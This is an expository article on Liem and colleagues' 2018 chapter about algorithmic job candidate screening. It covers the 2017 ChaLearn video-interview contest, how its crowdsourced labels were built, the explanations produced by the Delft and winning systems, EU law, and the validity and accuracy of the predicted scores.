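# Cynthia Liem and colleagues on algorithmic job candidate screening

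## The 2018 chapter and the hiring contest behind it

Algorithmic job candidate screening is the use of computer programs to decide, or help decide, which job applicants an employer should interview. Liem, Langer and colleagues (2018), in *Psychology Meets Machine Learning*, examined the earliest stage of hiring, when an organization has a large pool of applicants, some of them presumably suitable. The organization knows little about them beyond a resume or perhaps a short video, and it has to assess them all to choose a smaller number for the next stage, which may be an in-person interview. The chapter discusses how an algorithm could help with this, and what psychologists and computer scientists would each need to know before trusting the result.

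Psychologists who study hiring and machine learning researchers mean different things by "explanation." The psychologists want to know which facts about an applicant go into the system, whether theory and evidence support using them, and whether the procedure that collected them gives consistent results. The machine learning researchers want to know why an algorithm picks up the patterns it does. Liem and her co-authors wrote the chapter as a tutorial for each group on what the other means by the word.

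Cynthia Liem and Andrew Demetriou worked in the Multimedia Computing Group at Delft University of Technology. Markus Langer and Cornelius König were at Saarland University, and Annemarie Hiemstra and Marise Born were at Erasmus University Rotterdam. The seventh author, Achmadnoer Sukma Wicaksana, had studied under Liem in Delft and had since moved to Datasintesa Teknologi Nusantara in Jakarta. The psychologists drew on a century of research in their field, including their own studies of video resumes, how accurately interviewers judge people and how applicants react to automated interviews. The computer scientists contributed machine learning methods and a working example, the Delft system, which scores short videos with a deliberately simple model so that a recruiter can follow it.

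Their discussions took place within a project called Big Data in Psychological Assessment, which the European Commission funded from 2017 to 2019 under its Erasmus+ program. The project aimed partly to work out what skills and training people in this area would need. A contest on scoring online videos, which Liem and Wicaksana had entered, gave the group something concrete to disagree about. In the forum post *Welcome*, Sergio Escalera (2017) had told entrants that the organizers would invite top-ranked teams to write for a Springer volume on explainable models. The chapter appeared in that volume, which Escalera co-edited. Liem and Wicaksana were therefore writing in a book that the contest's organizers edited, but they still raised doubts about the contest's labels.

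### What x, f(x) and y mean to each discipline

The common ground in the chapter is supervised learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program works out a rule from examples with known answers. Each example has an input x, a list of d numbers, and a label y, the value the rule should produce. The task is to find a function f for which f(x) is close to y. A researcher first chooses a type of model for f, such as a straight line, a decision tree or a neural network. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters (for a straight line, the slope and intercept) to minimize some measure of error on the training examples, such as the sum of the squared gaps between f(x) and y. Finally, the researcher runs f on a test set of examples that were not used in training, to check that the rule also works on new data.

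Liem and colleagues point out that the statistics are the same whether the numbers describe flower petals, credit scores or diagnoses, so people have to give the procedure its meaning. People choose x and y, and decide how much each kind of mistake should count. In a medical test, a missed disease may matter far more than a false alarm, but training will not account for that unless somebody writes it into the error measure. People also tacitly assume that future inputs will resemble the existing ones and that y is correct. Machine learning researchers often call y the "ground truth", a term that presumes y is correct.

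The chapter shows how differently the disciplines use the same formula through two examples with the same y, a human resources advisor's rating of a candidate. The psychologist gives candidates an IQ test and a personality questionnaire. x consists of six scores, one for IQ and five for personality, and f is a linear regression, which multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. The psychologist then reports a finding about x, namely that conscientiousness predicts the advisor's rating and neuroticism makes no significant contribution.

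The machine learning researcher starts from a portrait photo of 256 by 256 pixels, or 65,536 intensity values. An optional step condenses these into a histogram of 128 numbers, which records how often each intensity level occurs but not where in the picture. A neural network then maps the numbers to the rating. This time the finding is about f, the mapping from input to rating. On the test set, the network's predictions miss the advisor's rating by 0.3 on average, where a linear regression would have missed by 0.4.

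Each side is likely to find the other's result unsatisfying. The psychologist will ask why pixel intensity should relate to a person's suitability, since in psychology theory and explicit hypotheses drive the choice of x. The machine learning researcher will ask whether another model would have predicted the rating better, which psychologists do not usually check. Liem and colleagues say that people in machine learning hardly ever question whether y captures what it is supposed to capture. Psychologists routinely ask this, as a question of validity.

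### Four ways to combine them

The chapter describes four ways of joining the two approaches, and Liem and colleagues expect them to be received very differently. The mildest keeps the psychologist's test scores (x) and the advisor's rating (y) but replaces the linear regression (f) with another statistical model. They think this would be uncontroversial and easy to adopt, since x and y keep their meaning and psychologists never focused mainly on f.

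Another possibility keeps the machine learning pipeline, with raw recordings as input, but has people choose the features based on psychology. A feature is a measured property of the input, such as the intensity histogram. A psychologically informed feature might record how often a speaker raises the cheeks or how many different words the speaker uses. Machine learning researchers tend to regard hand-made features as old-fashioned, because models that find their own features in raw data usually predict better. Psychologists will find such features cruder than the constructs they are used to, which are qualities such as intelligence or extraversion that nobody can observe directly. Liem and colleagues still favor this approach because it helps keep the information in the system open to human interpretation, and the Delft system uses it.

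Machine learning could also replace a psychological test. A model would turn a video into, say, an extraversion score, which would go into a larger prediction in place of a questionnaire score. People can design the features for this step or let the model learn its own, which computer scientists call representation learning. This approach is attractive because the output has a form psychologists already know. But the model may have learned some other pattern in the data that merely correlates with the score, so Liem and colleagues call for "extreme care" and extensive validation.

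End-to-end learning predicts a hiring rating directly from a video, with no intermediate steps. Liem and colleagues consider this the most controversial option and doubt that it will lead to meaningful collaboration, because it gives psychologists no interpretable variable between the recording and the rating. Their objection, which isn't about accuracy, is less clear-cut than it looks. An end-to-end model can be technically very close to one that replaces a test, with the same kind of network working on the same videos, but it outputs the hiring judgment itself instead of a trait with decades of research behind it. A psychologist can at least compare a trait score with an established test, even if the network behind it is about as opaque as one that produces hiring scores. Liem and colleagues seem to rank the options by how many such checks remain between the applicant and the decision.

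### The 2017 contest

ChaLearn, an organization that runs machine learning competitions, opened its *2017 Looking at People CVPR/IJCNN Coopetition* on January 10, 2017. It was part of a larger project on "speed interviews", which aimed to help recruiters and job seekers with automatic recommendations based on multimedia CVs. In two rounds in 2016, teams had already been asked to predict personality traits from the same clips. In 2017, they also had to say whether a recruiter should invite the person to an interview and justify their answer in writing. The event was called a "coopetition" because teams competed for prizes but had to share their code and could build on one another's.

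The organizers gave their reasons for wanting explanations in *Design of an Explainable Machine Learning Challenge for Video Interviews* (2017). They hoped to find out which visual aspects of a person matter to such judgments, how these relate to the suggested decision, and perhaps where undesirable biases come in. Escalante, Kaya and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining First Impressions*, put it more pointedly. They did not want this research to produce systems that dislike someone's face and refuse an interview; they wanted systems that explain why a biased human assessor refused it. That sits a little awkwardly with the task itself, in which the entrant's program made the recommendation and a recruiter was the imagined user. (Escalante and colleagues include the organizers and also members of both teams that finished the contest, Liem and Wicaksana among them.)

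The contest used the First Impressions data, 10,000 clips of about 15 seconds each. Teams trained their systems on 6,000 clips. They could submit predictions for another 2,000, the validation set, and see their scores immediately. The last 2,000 formed the test set, for which each team could submit predictions at most five times.

In the accuracy stage, the organizers ranked teams by how closely they predicted each test clip's interviewability score, a number from 0 to 1. Teams also sent in predictions for five personality traits. Contest accuracy was one minus the mean absolute error, so a system whose predictions missed the labels by 0.08 on average would score 0.92.

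The explanation stage required a text for every clip, with an optional image, to say why the system had made its recommendation. Experts in behavioral psychology, recruitment, machine learning and computer vision served as the jury. According to ChaLearn, they gave marks from 0 to 5 on five criteria:

- clarity, meaning understandable text in proper English
- explainability, or whether the text gives relevant reasons for the hiring decision
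- soundness, or whether the reasons seem rational and tied to cues that psychologists use
- model interpretability, or whether the text helps a reader understand how the model works
- creativity

The jury could not read thousands of explanations, so it worked from a small sample. For the validation set, the organizers sorted the clips into ten clusters by their six labels and took the clip nearest the center of each cluster. Of the 72 participants who registered, four submitted valid entries in the accuracy stage. Only the Delft team and the team that had won the accuracy stage completed the explanation stage, and they tied for first place.

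### How the clips got their scores

In *ChaLearn LAP 2016*, Ponce-López, Chen and colleagues (2016) describe how they assembled the clips. They downloaded 13,951 high-definition YouTube videos, found that question-and-answer videos suited them best, and manually discarded those that were too short or not in English. Software then searched the remaining 8,581 videos for stretches showing exactly one face and cut 32,139 candidate clips. A second manual check removed clips with poor sound, abrupt cuts, advertising or unsuitable content, leaving 10,000 clips from 3,060 videos on 2,764 channels, with no more than six from any one video. Common tags on the videos include "vlog", "makeup" and "funny". A professional service later transcribed the speech, about 43 words per clip.

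The organizers first considered interviewing people and giving them personality tests, but decided that the results would be biased and variable and that they could not collect enough of them. They settled for apparent personality, the traits that strangers attribute to someone after a brief look. *First Impressions*, a survey of the field by Jacques Junior, Güçlütürk and colleagues (2018), describes behavior as a function of the person and the situation, B = f(P, S), and apparent personality as a function of the person, the situation and the observer, A = f(P, S, O).

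The traits were the Big Five, the standard description of personality in psychology. The observers were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They were instructed to imagine themselves as human resources specialists at a fast-growing company, judging the personality of candidates who had already passed a competence check for various positions and deciding whom to interview. Each screen showed two clips side by side. For every trait, the worker chose the left person, the right person or "don't know", guided by a single pair of adjectives. The last question was which of the two the worker would rather invite to an interview. The table sets the survey's definitions of the traits beside the adjectives from the screen.

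| Trait | What the trait contrasts | Adjectives on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | imagination, curiosity and creativity with shallowness | imaginative or practical |
| Conscientiousness | organization and reliability with carelessness | organized or sloppy |
| Extraversion | talkativeness and assertiveness with silence and reserve | friendly or reserved |
| Agreeableness | kindness, trust and warmth with hostility and selfishness | authentic or self-interested |
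| Neuroticism | anxiety and moodiness with emotional stability | comfortable or uneasy |

Neuroticism is scored in reverse in the data. A high score means that a person came across as comfortable, so high scores are favorable on all five scales.

The organizers had workers compare pairs of clips because workers differ in how harshly they grade, and nobody can correct for this when each worker supplies only a few labels. Choosing between two people doesn't require a shared scale. The drawback is that N clips make N(N − 1)/2 possible pairs, or nearly 50 million for 10,000 clips. In *Overcoming Calibration Problems in Pattern Labeling with Pairwise Ratings*, Chen, Escalera and colleagues (2016) ran simulations to see how many pairs a given accuracy would require, and found the method affordable. The budget paid for 321,684 comparisons by some 2,500 workers. This covered well under one percent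 of the possible pairs, but each clip appeared in about 64 comparisons. An algorithm selected the pairs so that short chains of comparisons linked all the clips.

The count of 321,684 pairs needs a small correction. Jacques Junior, Palmero and colleagues (2020) released the raw answers in *Person Perception Biases Exposed* and put the total at around 345,000 pairs. The lower figure is exactly the number of usable answers to the extraversion question, excluding "don't knows". Usable answers to the other questions range from 307,513 for openness to 323,178 for the interview.

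To turn choices into scores, the organizers fitted a Bradley-Terry-Luce model. It assigns every clip a score s and assumes that the probability of a worker choosing clip A over clip B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

When the scores are equal, the probability is one half, and it approaches 1 as A's lead grows. Maximum likelihood fitting finds the scores under which the workers' actual choices would have been most probable.

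Suppose workers prefer clip A to clip B in three out of four comparisons and B to clip C in two out of three, and nobody compares A with C. In the model, a probability of 3/4 corresponds to a score difference of ln 3, about 1.10, and a probability of 2/3 to a difference of ln 2, about 0.69. A's score is therefore 1.79 higher than C's, and the model predicts that workers would prefer A to C with a probability of 6/7, or 86 percent. Rescaling the scores linearly so that C gets 0 and A gets 1 puts B at 0.39.

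In the real data, only one worker judged each pair, so no pair could yield a proportion such as three out of four. A clip's score depends on dozens of single judgments comparing it with different clips, and on how those clips did in their other comparisons. The organizers fitted the model separately for each of the six questions and rescaled the results to run from 0 to 1. A clip's interviewability score is therefore relative to the other clips in the collection. This score was the y that the contestants' systems had to predict.

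## Explainability: what the Delft system shows, and to whom

The Delft system measures 98 properties of a clip, in six groups. A linear model for each group turns its measurements into a predicted score, and another linear model combines the six predictions. The same arrangement, refitted for each trait, predicts the Big Five. Sukma Wicaksana developed this extended version after the contest, in the master's thesis *Layered Regression Analysis on Multimodal Approach for Personality and Job Candidacy Prediction* (2017).

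### From a clip to a score

| Group | Features | What the software measures |
|---|---|---|
| Facial action units | 52 | how often and how strongly 18 small facial movements occur, such as lowering the brow |
| Emotions | 21 | the same for seven combinations of these movements, such as happiness and fear |
| Facial movement | 3 | how much the face moves overall, and how varied the movement is |
| Voice | 12 | pitch, loudness and how they vary |
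| Word counts | 2 | total words and different words |
| Readability indexes | 8 | formulas that estimate how hard a text is to read |

Action units come from the Facial Action Coding System, a catalogue that breaks expressions down into movements such as raising the cheeks. A free program called OpenFace finds the face in each frame and detects the units. For each one the Delft system records the share of frames in which it appears, its greatest intensity and its average intensity. (Lip sucking has only the share of frames, which is why there are 52 features and not 54.)

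The system defines each emotion as a fixed combination of facial movements, called action units. Happiness requires raised cheeks and pulled-up lip corners in the same frame, while fear requires seven action units at once. In Sukma Wicaksana's correlation tables, the peak intensity of contempt correlates with interviewability at 0.16, almost as strongly as that of happiness, at 0.18. It seems unlikely that people preferred to interview candidates who looked contemptuous. The definition of contempt also includes pulled-up lip corners, so the feature is probably detecting smiles. A recruiter could easily understand the label "contempt" and still be misled by it.

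To measure movement, the system builds a grayscale image in which a pixel is brighter the more it changes during the clip. It uses only the cropped face, because pixels change across the whole frame when a vlogger films on a walk. The voice features are the hardest for a layperson to follow, since they include measures like the location of autocorrelation peaks, a technical clue to pitch. The word counts and readability indexes come from the transcripts. Wicaksana and Liem included them as a possible hint of mental ability, although the indexes were designed for written texts, which are usually longer than the transcript of a 15-second clip.

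Many of these features are correlated. All eight readability indexes, for example, measure roughly the same thing, which makes it hard to determine by regression how much weight each should get. Principal component analysis (PCA) addresses this by replacing the original features with uncorrelated components, each a weighted sum of the originals. The first component captures as much of the variation in the data as a single weighted sum can, the second captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. Wicaksana kept only enough components to cover 90 percent of the variation.

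A toy example with two features shows how to trace a weight back. Let w be the number of words spoken and u the number of different words, both rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and suppose their correlation is 0.9. PCA gives two components:

p = 0.71w + 0.71u

q = 0.71w − 0.71u

The first captures 95 percent of the variation, so q can go. Suppose the regression on p then yields

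score = 0.50 + 0.10p

Substituting the definition of p gives

score = 0.50 + 0.071w + 0.071u

If the word-count group has a weight of 0.3 in the second regression, each feature in the group has a final weight of 0.3 × 0.071, or about 0.02. Someone who speaks one standard deviation more words than average, and is average in everything else, gains about 0.02 on the final score.

The example also shows that the method can correctly trace the program's arithmetic without showing what the people who judged the clips responded to. Because p treats w and u alike, both get the same weight, even if the judges cared only about how much somebody said and not about the variety of words.

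The extended version uses PCA only where it worked best, which for interviewability was in the movement and readability groups and in the final combination. The other groups use ridge or lasso regression, which handle overlapping features by penalizing large weights. Their weights apply directly to the original features, so they don't need to be traced back.

The contest entry, described in *Human-Explainable Features for Job Candidate Screening Prediction* (Sukma Wicaksana and Liem, 2017), was simpler. It used four groups of features, 65 in total, and left out emotions and voice. It applied PCA and an ordinary regression to each group, then took the plain average of the four predictions as the final score. The team heard of the contest too late to formally enter the accuracy stage, and built the entry with the explanation stage in mind.

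### What the report explains

For every clip, the program writes a report with an entry for each feature. In the example Liem and colleagues print, the entry for the amount of spoken words gives a typical range of 0 to 90 and then the speaker's value, "47.000000 (percentile: 62)", which means the speaker said more words than 62 percent of the people in the 6,000 training clips. For the most influential features, the program adds a sentence on whether a higher value usually raises or lowers the assessment. In the contest entry, the program found these features by taking the two largest regression weights in each group and tracing each weight back to the two features that contributed most to it.

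Wicaksana and Liem listed every feature on purpose. They thought a practitioner who knows the field should decide whether to read all or part of the report, and they did not want to hide anything a user might care about. They also had no evidence yet of which features were valid signs of suitability, so they were reluctant to single out "good" ones. Wicaksana later conceded that the result may have been "somewhat long and overwhelming" and suggested graphs and a smarter selection.

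Such a report only partly explains how the program computed a score. It lists the measurements, how unusual they are and, for some of them, whether they raise or lower the score. It omits the weights, so a reader cannot work out why the prediction was 0.47 and not 0.57. The report also does not explain why an employer should care how many words a person says in 15 seconds. The entry on spoken words comes under a remark that cognitive capability may be important for the job, but nothing in the calculation supports this justification.

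A longer sample in the thesis shows another problem. The speaker said 31 words and has a predicted interviewability of 0.47. Two readability indices put the speech at second-grade and seventh-grade level, a discrepancy the report does warn about. The speaker's average facial movement is at percentile 0, the bottom of the range, yet the template text says that this person moves a lot, so using a simple model did not prevent an error in the text that describes it.

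### The winner's tree

Kaya, Gürpınar and Salah took nearly the opposite approach in *Multi-modal Score Fusion and Decision Trees for Explainable Automatic Job Candidate Screening*. They built the most accurate predictor they could, though no recruiter could follow its calculations, and attached a simple explanation afterwards. A neural network trained to recognize faces and then emotions supplied thousands of facial features, and a second method of describing the face added 50,112 more. Other software described the voice and the scene in the first frame. The team fed all this into two sets of models and combined their predictions with a random forest, a large collection of decision trees.

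The explanation comes from a single, much smaller decision tree, which works like a flowchart of yes-or-no questions. The team first marked each predicted trait as high or low, depending on whether it was above the training average. From these five marks, the tree predicts whether the person gets an invitation. Its predictions matched the labels, also split into high and low, 94.2 percent of the time. The tree checks agreeableness first, and if it is low, only three of the eight possible paths lead to an invitation. The program turns the path into a sentence or two naming the traits that decided the outcome, and adds a picture of the face and a bar graph of the scores. The team also trained a gender classifier so that the text could say "lady" or "gentleman".

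These reasons are short, but they can mislead. In one sample, a woman is invited "due to her high apparent agreeableness and neuroticism impression". A high neuroticism score in this data means that a person seems less neurotic, so she had come across as comfortable, but a recruiter would have understood the opposite. Escalante and colleagues later printed the same example with "non-neuroticism" instead.

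The interview score also came from a random forest, not from the tree. When the two disagreed, the text opened with a warning and a suggestion to evaluate the person again. When they agreed, the tree still showed only a plausible way to reach the same result, which may not be how the random forest reached it.

Sukma Wicaksana objected that splitting scores into high and low puts someone just above average in the same class as the best scorer, and lets a tiny difference near the average change the decision. The bar graph partly answers the first complaint by showing the actual scores. It is harder to answer the further objection that the explanation stops at the trait, which is where the Delft report would start. A reader learns that the woman seemed agreeable but not why, apart from a general statement that the impression came mainly from her face.

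### What the jury made of them

Other teams worked on explanations but never submitted them for the test clips. The table gives the jury's average marks for the two entries it received, with standard deviations after the ± sign.

| Criterion | Delft contest entry | Winning system |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 3.33 ± 1.43 | 4.31 ± 0.54 |
| Explainability | 3.23 ± 0.87 | 3.58 ± 0.64 |
| Soundness | 3.43 ± 0.92 | 3.40 ± 0.66 |
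| Model interpretability | 2.40 ± 1.02 | 3.83 ± 0.69 |
| Creativity | 3.40 ± 0.80 | 2.67 ± 0.75 |
| Mean | 3.16 | 3.56 |

Kaya and colleagues report that the organizers declared a tie because the mean marks did not differ significantly and the Delft entry had done better on creativity. With two entries and a small sample of clips, the marks can't show which approach to explanation is better in general.

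The gap in model interpretability is still striking, because the Delft team had given up accuracy to have an interpretable model. But the jury judged whether the explanations helped a reader understand how the model works, and this depends on the text. The winner's sentence gives readers a rule, that high agreeableness and a comfortable manner lead to an invitation. The Delft report lists 65 entries with numbers to six decimal places and no weights, so readers get only measurements. The Delft model was easier to understand for somebody who had the equations, but the jury had only the report.

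A jury of this kind cannot check whether a clear explanation is also faithful to the model, and none of the five criteria measured faithfulness directly. The winner's rule describes a stand-in for the random forest, but a reader who finds it clear may believe that it describes the forest itself. Sukma Wicaksana maintained after the contest that the Delft output was the more interpretable of the two. That is defensible if interpretability means being able to trace a score to its sources, though the jury evidently understood it differently.

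Tim Miller's review of social science research, which Liem and colleagues later drew on, helps explain the result. When people explain something to one another, they usually select a few causes, say why one thing happened rather than another, and fit the explanation to the listener. AI researchers, the chapter says, have concentrated almost entirely on presenting causes. The Delft report also presents causes and leaves the reader to select among them.

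### Four audiences

It matters a good deal who an explanation is for. Psychologists ask about the inputs, and machine learning researchers ask about the algorithm. In their chapter, Liem and colleagues also consider applicants and hiring managers, whom the system would directly affect.

In the research that Liem and colleagues review, applicants care whether a procedure is visibly related to the job, lets them show what they can do, and treats everyone alike. They also want honest information and timely feedback. Much of this research follows psychologist Stephen Gilliland's 1993 model of fair selection. An algorithm can at least appear to treat everyone alike, but applicants often don't know how to present themselves well to it. They may also feel slighted that nobody from the company looked at their application.

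Hiring managers want a tool that saves time, is easy to use and leaves them in control. They also think about how applicants will react and whether somebody might sue. Liem and colleagues say that transparency for hiring managers means knowing which characteristics count, seeing why one applicant came out ahead of another, and being able to tell a rejected applicant the reason. The Delft report shows well which characteristics count, but it explains poorly why one applicant came out ahead of another, because it compares each speaker with the training clips and not with the other applicants.

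A psychologist would find the inputs in the report but no evidence to support using them, and a machine learning researcher would skip the report and ask for the code. One document probably can't satisfy all four groups, and trying to include everything may have made this one less useful to the managers Wicaksana and Liem designed it for.

### Does explanation produce trust?

The chapter opens with the strong claim that data-driven assessment will "only be truly accepted and trusted" if it is certain to be explainable and transparent. The evidence it cites is more mixed. In a 2017 study, chapter co-author Markus Langer and colleagues compared a videoconference interview with an automated one, in which a virtual character asked the questions and software analyzed behavior such as smiling. People accepted the automated interview less, partly because it seemed less transparent and partly because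 it lacked warmth. The transparency finding supports the claim, but explaining the system would do little to make it warmer.

In 2018, Langer and colleagues gave participants information about an automated interview, including technical details and what the algorithm assessed. The information had both good and bad effects on participants' reactions. Liem and colleagues conclude that more transparency is not always better, and that technical details and a justification of the procedure may have different effects. They add that more openness about procedures and criteria may make users more skeptical.

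Explanation could still be necessary for trust without being enough to produce it, so the experiment does not refute the claim. But it does undermine the hope that makes the claim attractive, that a company can earn acceptance by disclosing more. If an applicant learns that software counts smiles and thinks this is a bad way to choose an accountant, the explanation has worked, and the applicant trusts the procedure less, arguably with good reason.

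The chapter's own account also casts doubt on the word "only". Hiring managers have long used unvalidated personality measures because these are appealing and easy to use. The managers evidently accepted them without a sound explanation.

In *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning*, a review of research on hiring, Campion (2025) quotes the chapter's sentence and replies that machine learning is not a "black box", because employers can control what information goes in and can usually inspect the variables and their weights. Campion adds that even for neural networks, software can produce descriptions of the features that matter. The reply is fair, but it concerns what a diligent specialist could find out, perhaps by going through hundreds of variables. Campion also says that published studies do not always report what their systems measure in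 terms that laypeople can interpret, and leaves open how employers could use the benefits of such tools to win candidates' trust. The problem the chapter raised therefore remains largely unsolved for applicants.

Rejected candidates are the people most likely to demand an explanation. Liem and colleagues doubt that these candidates gain much from hearing why an algorithm gave them a low score, or from seeing who succeeded instead. Constructive feedback for the next application might help more, and they call it a grand challenge to find out whether machine learning can provide it.

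The Delft report shows why this is difficult. A speaker told that they are at the 25th percentile for number of words could conclude that they should talk faster. Doing so might well raise their score, but it would not make them better at the job. Escalante and colleagues mention a system by Iftekhar Naim and colleagues that recommends how interviewees can improve their "hirability" score. The value of such advice depends on how well the score measures suitability for the job.

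### What EU law requires

The 2018 chapter cites the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, under which applicants may demand insight into how algorithms process their data. When a fully automated decision has legal or similarly serious effects, the regulation entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved. The EU's Court of Justice clarified this right in February 2025, in a case about an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. By that standard, giving a rejected applicant the full Delft report might not fulfill a company's duty.

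The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. It also gives people significantly affected by a decision based on such a system the right to a clear explanation from the employer of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Such an explanation is closer to what the chapter's hiring managers wanted than to a list of features. The Act's rules on high-risk hiring tools were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for these tools to December 2, 2027 at the latest.

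Since February 2, 2025, the Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace from biometric data such as facial images, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's guidelines extend the ban to recruitment. The ban does not cover detecting an obvious expression, such as a smile, unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. A hiring tool might therefore be allowed to use the 52 action-unit features, but the ban appears to cover the 21 emotion features, which classify the same movements as happiness, fear or anger. Wicaksana added the emotion features because an emotion is easier to interpret than a list of muscle movements.

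Employers may not lose much by going without facial features. According to Campion, research so far suggests that these features add little to the prediction, and few reputable vendors still offer them because the public dislikes them and this creates legal risks.

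## Validity: what the scores measure

A program that counts the words in a transcript is perfectly reliable because it gives the same count every time. The Delft report implies that the count is also a sign of cognitive capability, which is a claim about validity. Liem and colleagues explain that validity belongs to the interpretation of a measurement, not to the measurement itself. The same word count can be a valid measure of how much somebody talked but a poor measure of how well they think.

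Human judgments are often unreliable too. When interviewers chat freely with applicants and share no standard for judging the answers, one may want to hire someone another would reject. Fixed questions and scoring rules make their ratings more consistent. An unreliable rating can't be a good measure of anything, because much of it is noise, but a reliable one can still measure the wrong thing, as when two interviewers agree because they both favor tall applicants.

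### Evidence for validity

Liem and colleagues imagine a company that wants to hire a programmer but asks applicants how they behave in a conflict, and then treats their scores as a measure of programming skill. They use the example to show how many ways an interview can fail.

The questions leave out programming altogether, so the interview lacks content validity, which requires a test to cover all the relevant aspects of what it should measure. It also lacks construct validity, which is evidence that a score reflects the quality it is meant to measure when that quality can't be observed directly. A measure of programming skill should correlate with other measures of that skill, such as a coding test, and only weakly with unrelated qualities, such as how outgoing someone is. There is also no reason to expect criterion validity, a correlation with the outcome that matters, which here is how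 well the person later programs on the job.

A test can have criterion validity even if nobody knows which constructs it reflects. An airline might test applicants in a flight simulator, hire some, and later compare the hires' scores with their performance as pilots. If the scores predict performance, the airline can use them without knowing whether they reflect attention, calmness or something else. An employer could defend an opaque video score in the same way, but only with data on how applicants later performed.

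### The argument about labels

The chapter's central argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A supervised learning algorithm cannot notice when its labels measure the wrong thing.
2. In most applications of machine learning, somebody can check the labels against the physical world. Examples are which digit a person wrote and whether a patient has a disease.
3. When people supply the labels, researchers usually check whether the labels are consistent. They look for agreement between annotators, for clear majorities, or for fitted scores that reproduce the original choices.
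4. Nobody can observe a construct such as conscientiousness directly, so consistent labels may consistently reflect something else.

If these points hold, high accuracy shows only that a program can reproduce the judgments of the people who supplied the labels, and someone still has to establish what the labels mean.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth point, which is hard to dispute. The third is Liem and colleagues' observation about what researchers in the field do, and they don't support it with a survey. They also call the missing check "criterion validity", which is a little confusing because they had earlier defined this as a correlation between test scores and an outcome. The two meanings are connected, because a label such as "would invite to an interview" stands in for later job performance. But a model could predict that label almost perfectly and still be useless for predicting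 performance.

Liem has since applied the same reasoning to music. In *Can't Trust the Feeling?* (2020), Liem and Chris Mostert examined programs that label recordings with qualities such as mood. The programs had done well in laboratory tests, but their output on a large open collection showed unexpected patterns that cast doubt on what the labels measured.

### What the crowdworkers were judging

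The contest organizers checked their labels for consistency. The fitted scores reproduced more than 65 percent of the workers' choices, while guessing would have reproduced about half. But only one worker had judged each pair of clips, so the organizers could not tell from the original data how much workers agreed. Escalante and colleagues describe a follow-up in which 12 people, six men and six women, all judged the same 100 pairs.

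They measured agreement by entropy, which is 0 when everyone makes the same choice and 1 when choices are split as evenly as possible. Average entropy ranged from 0.72 for conscientiousness, the most consistent trait, to 0.85 for openness. If everyone had chosen either left or right, 0.72 would correspond to an 80–20 split on every pair, and 0.85 to a split of about 72–28. Agreement was better than chance on all five traits, so people share first impressions to some extent. This is evidence that the judgments are reliable, but it doesn't establish what people were forming impressions of.

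Liem and colleagues had several reasons to doubt that the workers were judging five separate traits. The workers answered only one question per trait, whereas established questionnaires include many because each trait has several sides. For extraversion, they judged whether someone seemed "friendly" or "reserved". A psychologist would not accept that as a definition of extraversion, and friendliness is arguably closer to warmth, which is part of agreeableness. A full questionnaire would have been unrealistic because crowdworkers want to finish quickly, but Liem and colleagues suggest testing whether a few questions per trait would work better.

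The favorable adjective also came first in every question. A worker who liked the person on the left could click "left" every time without thinking about each trait. Questionnaire designers often reverse some of the questions to prevent this. Liem and colleagues are not sure reversing them would have helped here, since workers in a hurry might not notice the change.

The labels give this suspicion some support. Together, the five trait scores account for 91 percent of the variation in the interviewability score (R² = 0.91). Workers would produce a similar result if they simply chose the person they liked best on all six questions. But the instructions told workers to take competence for granted, so workers who followed them would have based the interview decision on personality, which would also produce a close relationship.

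The weights of the traits are another reason not to dismiss the labels entirely. Conscientiousness contributed most to the interviewability score and extraversion least. Research also links conscientiousness to job performance more consistently than any other trait, so the workers may have been thinking about the job. But the only question they answered about conscientiousness was whether someone looked "organized" or "sloppy", and they could have based their answer on a tidy room or neat hair.

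After looking at the clips with the highest and lowest scores, Liem and colleagues wondered whether the labels might really be "youthful attractiveness ratings". They did not test this. Measuring how much of the scores attractiveness explains would require separate ratings of attractiveness. Age also seems to have affected the scores differently for men and women.

Even a perfect measure of first impressions would be based on clips of people who were not applying for a job. Sukma Wicaksana points out that vloggers present themselves more casually than applicants, who try to impress an employer, and that no particular vacancy was at stake. The casual setting could have one advantage. Liem and colleagues note that interviews tend to show how people behave at their best, which may be a poor guide to how they behave on an ordinary workday. But vlogs don't show people on an ordinary workday either.

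The organizers reply that the contest was explicitly about apparent personality, so whether the labels reflect people's true personality was not the central question. They say the aim was to learn what lies behind outsiders' judgments, including biased ones. Liem and Wicaksana co-signed this reply.

The reply works for research on first impressions. A researcher studying which speakers a crowd would prefer to interview can use the crowd's choices as labels, and bias in those choices is part of what they are studying. The reply does not justify using the predictions to screen applicants, because an employer needs to know more than what strangers thought of a short clip. It also doesn't fully justify the trait labels. If workers were choosing whom they liked, "apparent extraversion" and "apparent conscientiousness" largely measure the same preference, and the labels are not valid measures even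 of how extraverted or conscientious people appeared.

### How high is high accuracy?

Liem and colleagues write that the contest results suggest personality and interviewability "can be predicted with high accuracy". Scores were around 0.9, but a program that gives everyone the average score, without analysing the clips, can still reach 0.8817 on interviewability because most clips have labels near the middle of the scale. One of the four valid entries scored lower than this, at 0.8721.

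The mean predictor is a better baseline than zero. The last two columns of the table are new calculations based on the published accuracies on the test clips.

| System | Contest accuracy | Average error | Error removed, compared with the mean predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean predictor | 0.8817 | 0.1183 | none |
| Delft contest entry | 0.8877 | 0.1123 | 5% |
| Delft extended version | 0.8950 | 0.1050 | 11% |
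| Winning system | 0.9209 | 0.0791 | 33% |

Seen this way, the Delft contest entry was only slightly better than giving everyone the same score. A recruiter most needs to identify the people with very high or low scores, and Escalante and colleagues acknowledge that guessing the average is safe for most clips but fails for those people.

The table also changes the picture of what explainability cost. The chapter describes the gap between the Delft system and the winner as small in absolute terms, and presents it as the price of a model that is easy to understand. The gap is indeed only about 0.026 on the contest's scale. But the winner improved on the mean predictor by just 0.039, and the extended Delft system achieved about a third of that improvement. (The chapter's own comparison uses 0.9198 for the winner, which is its score on the validation clips, beside a test score for the Delft system.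 The difference is too small to matter.)

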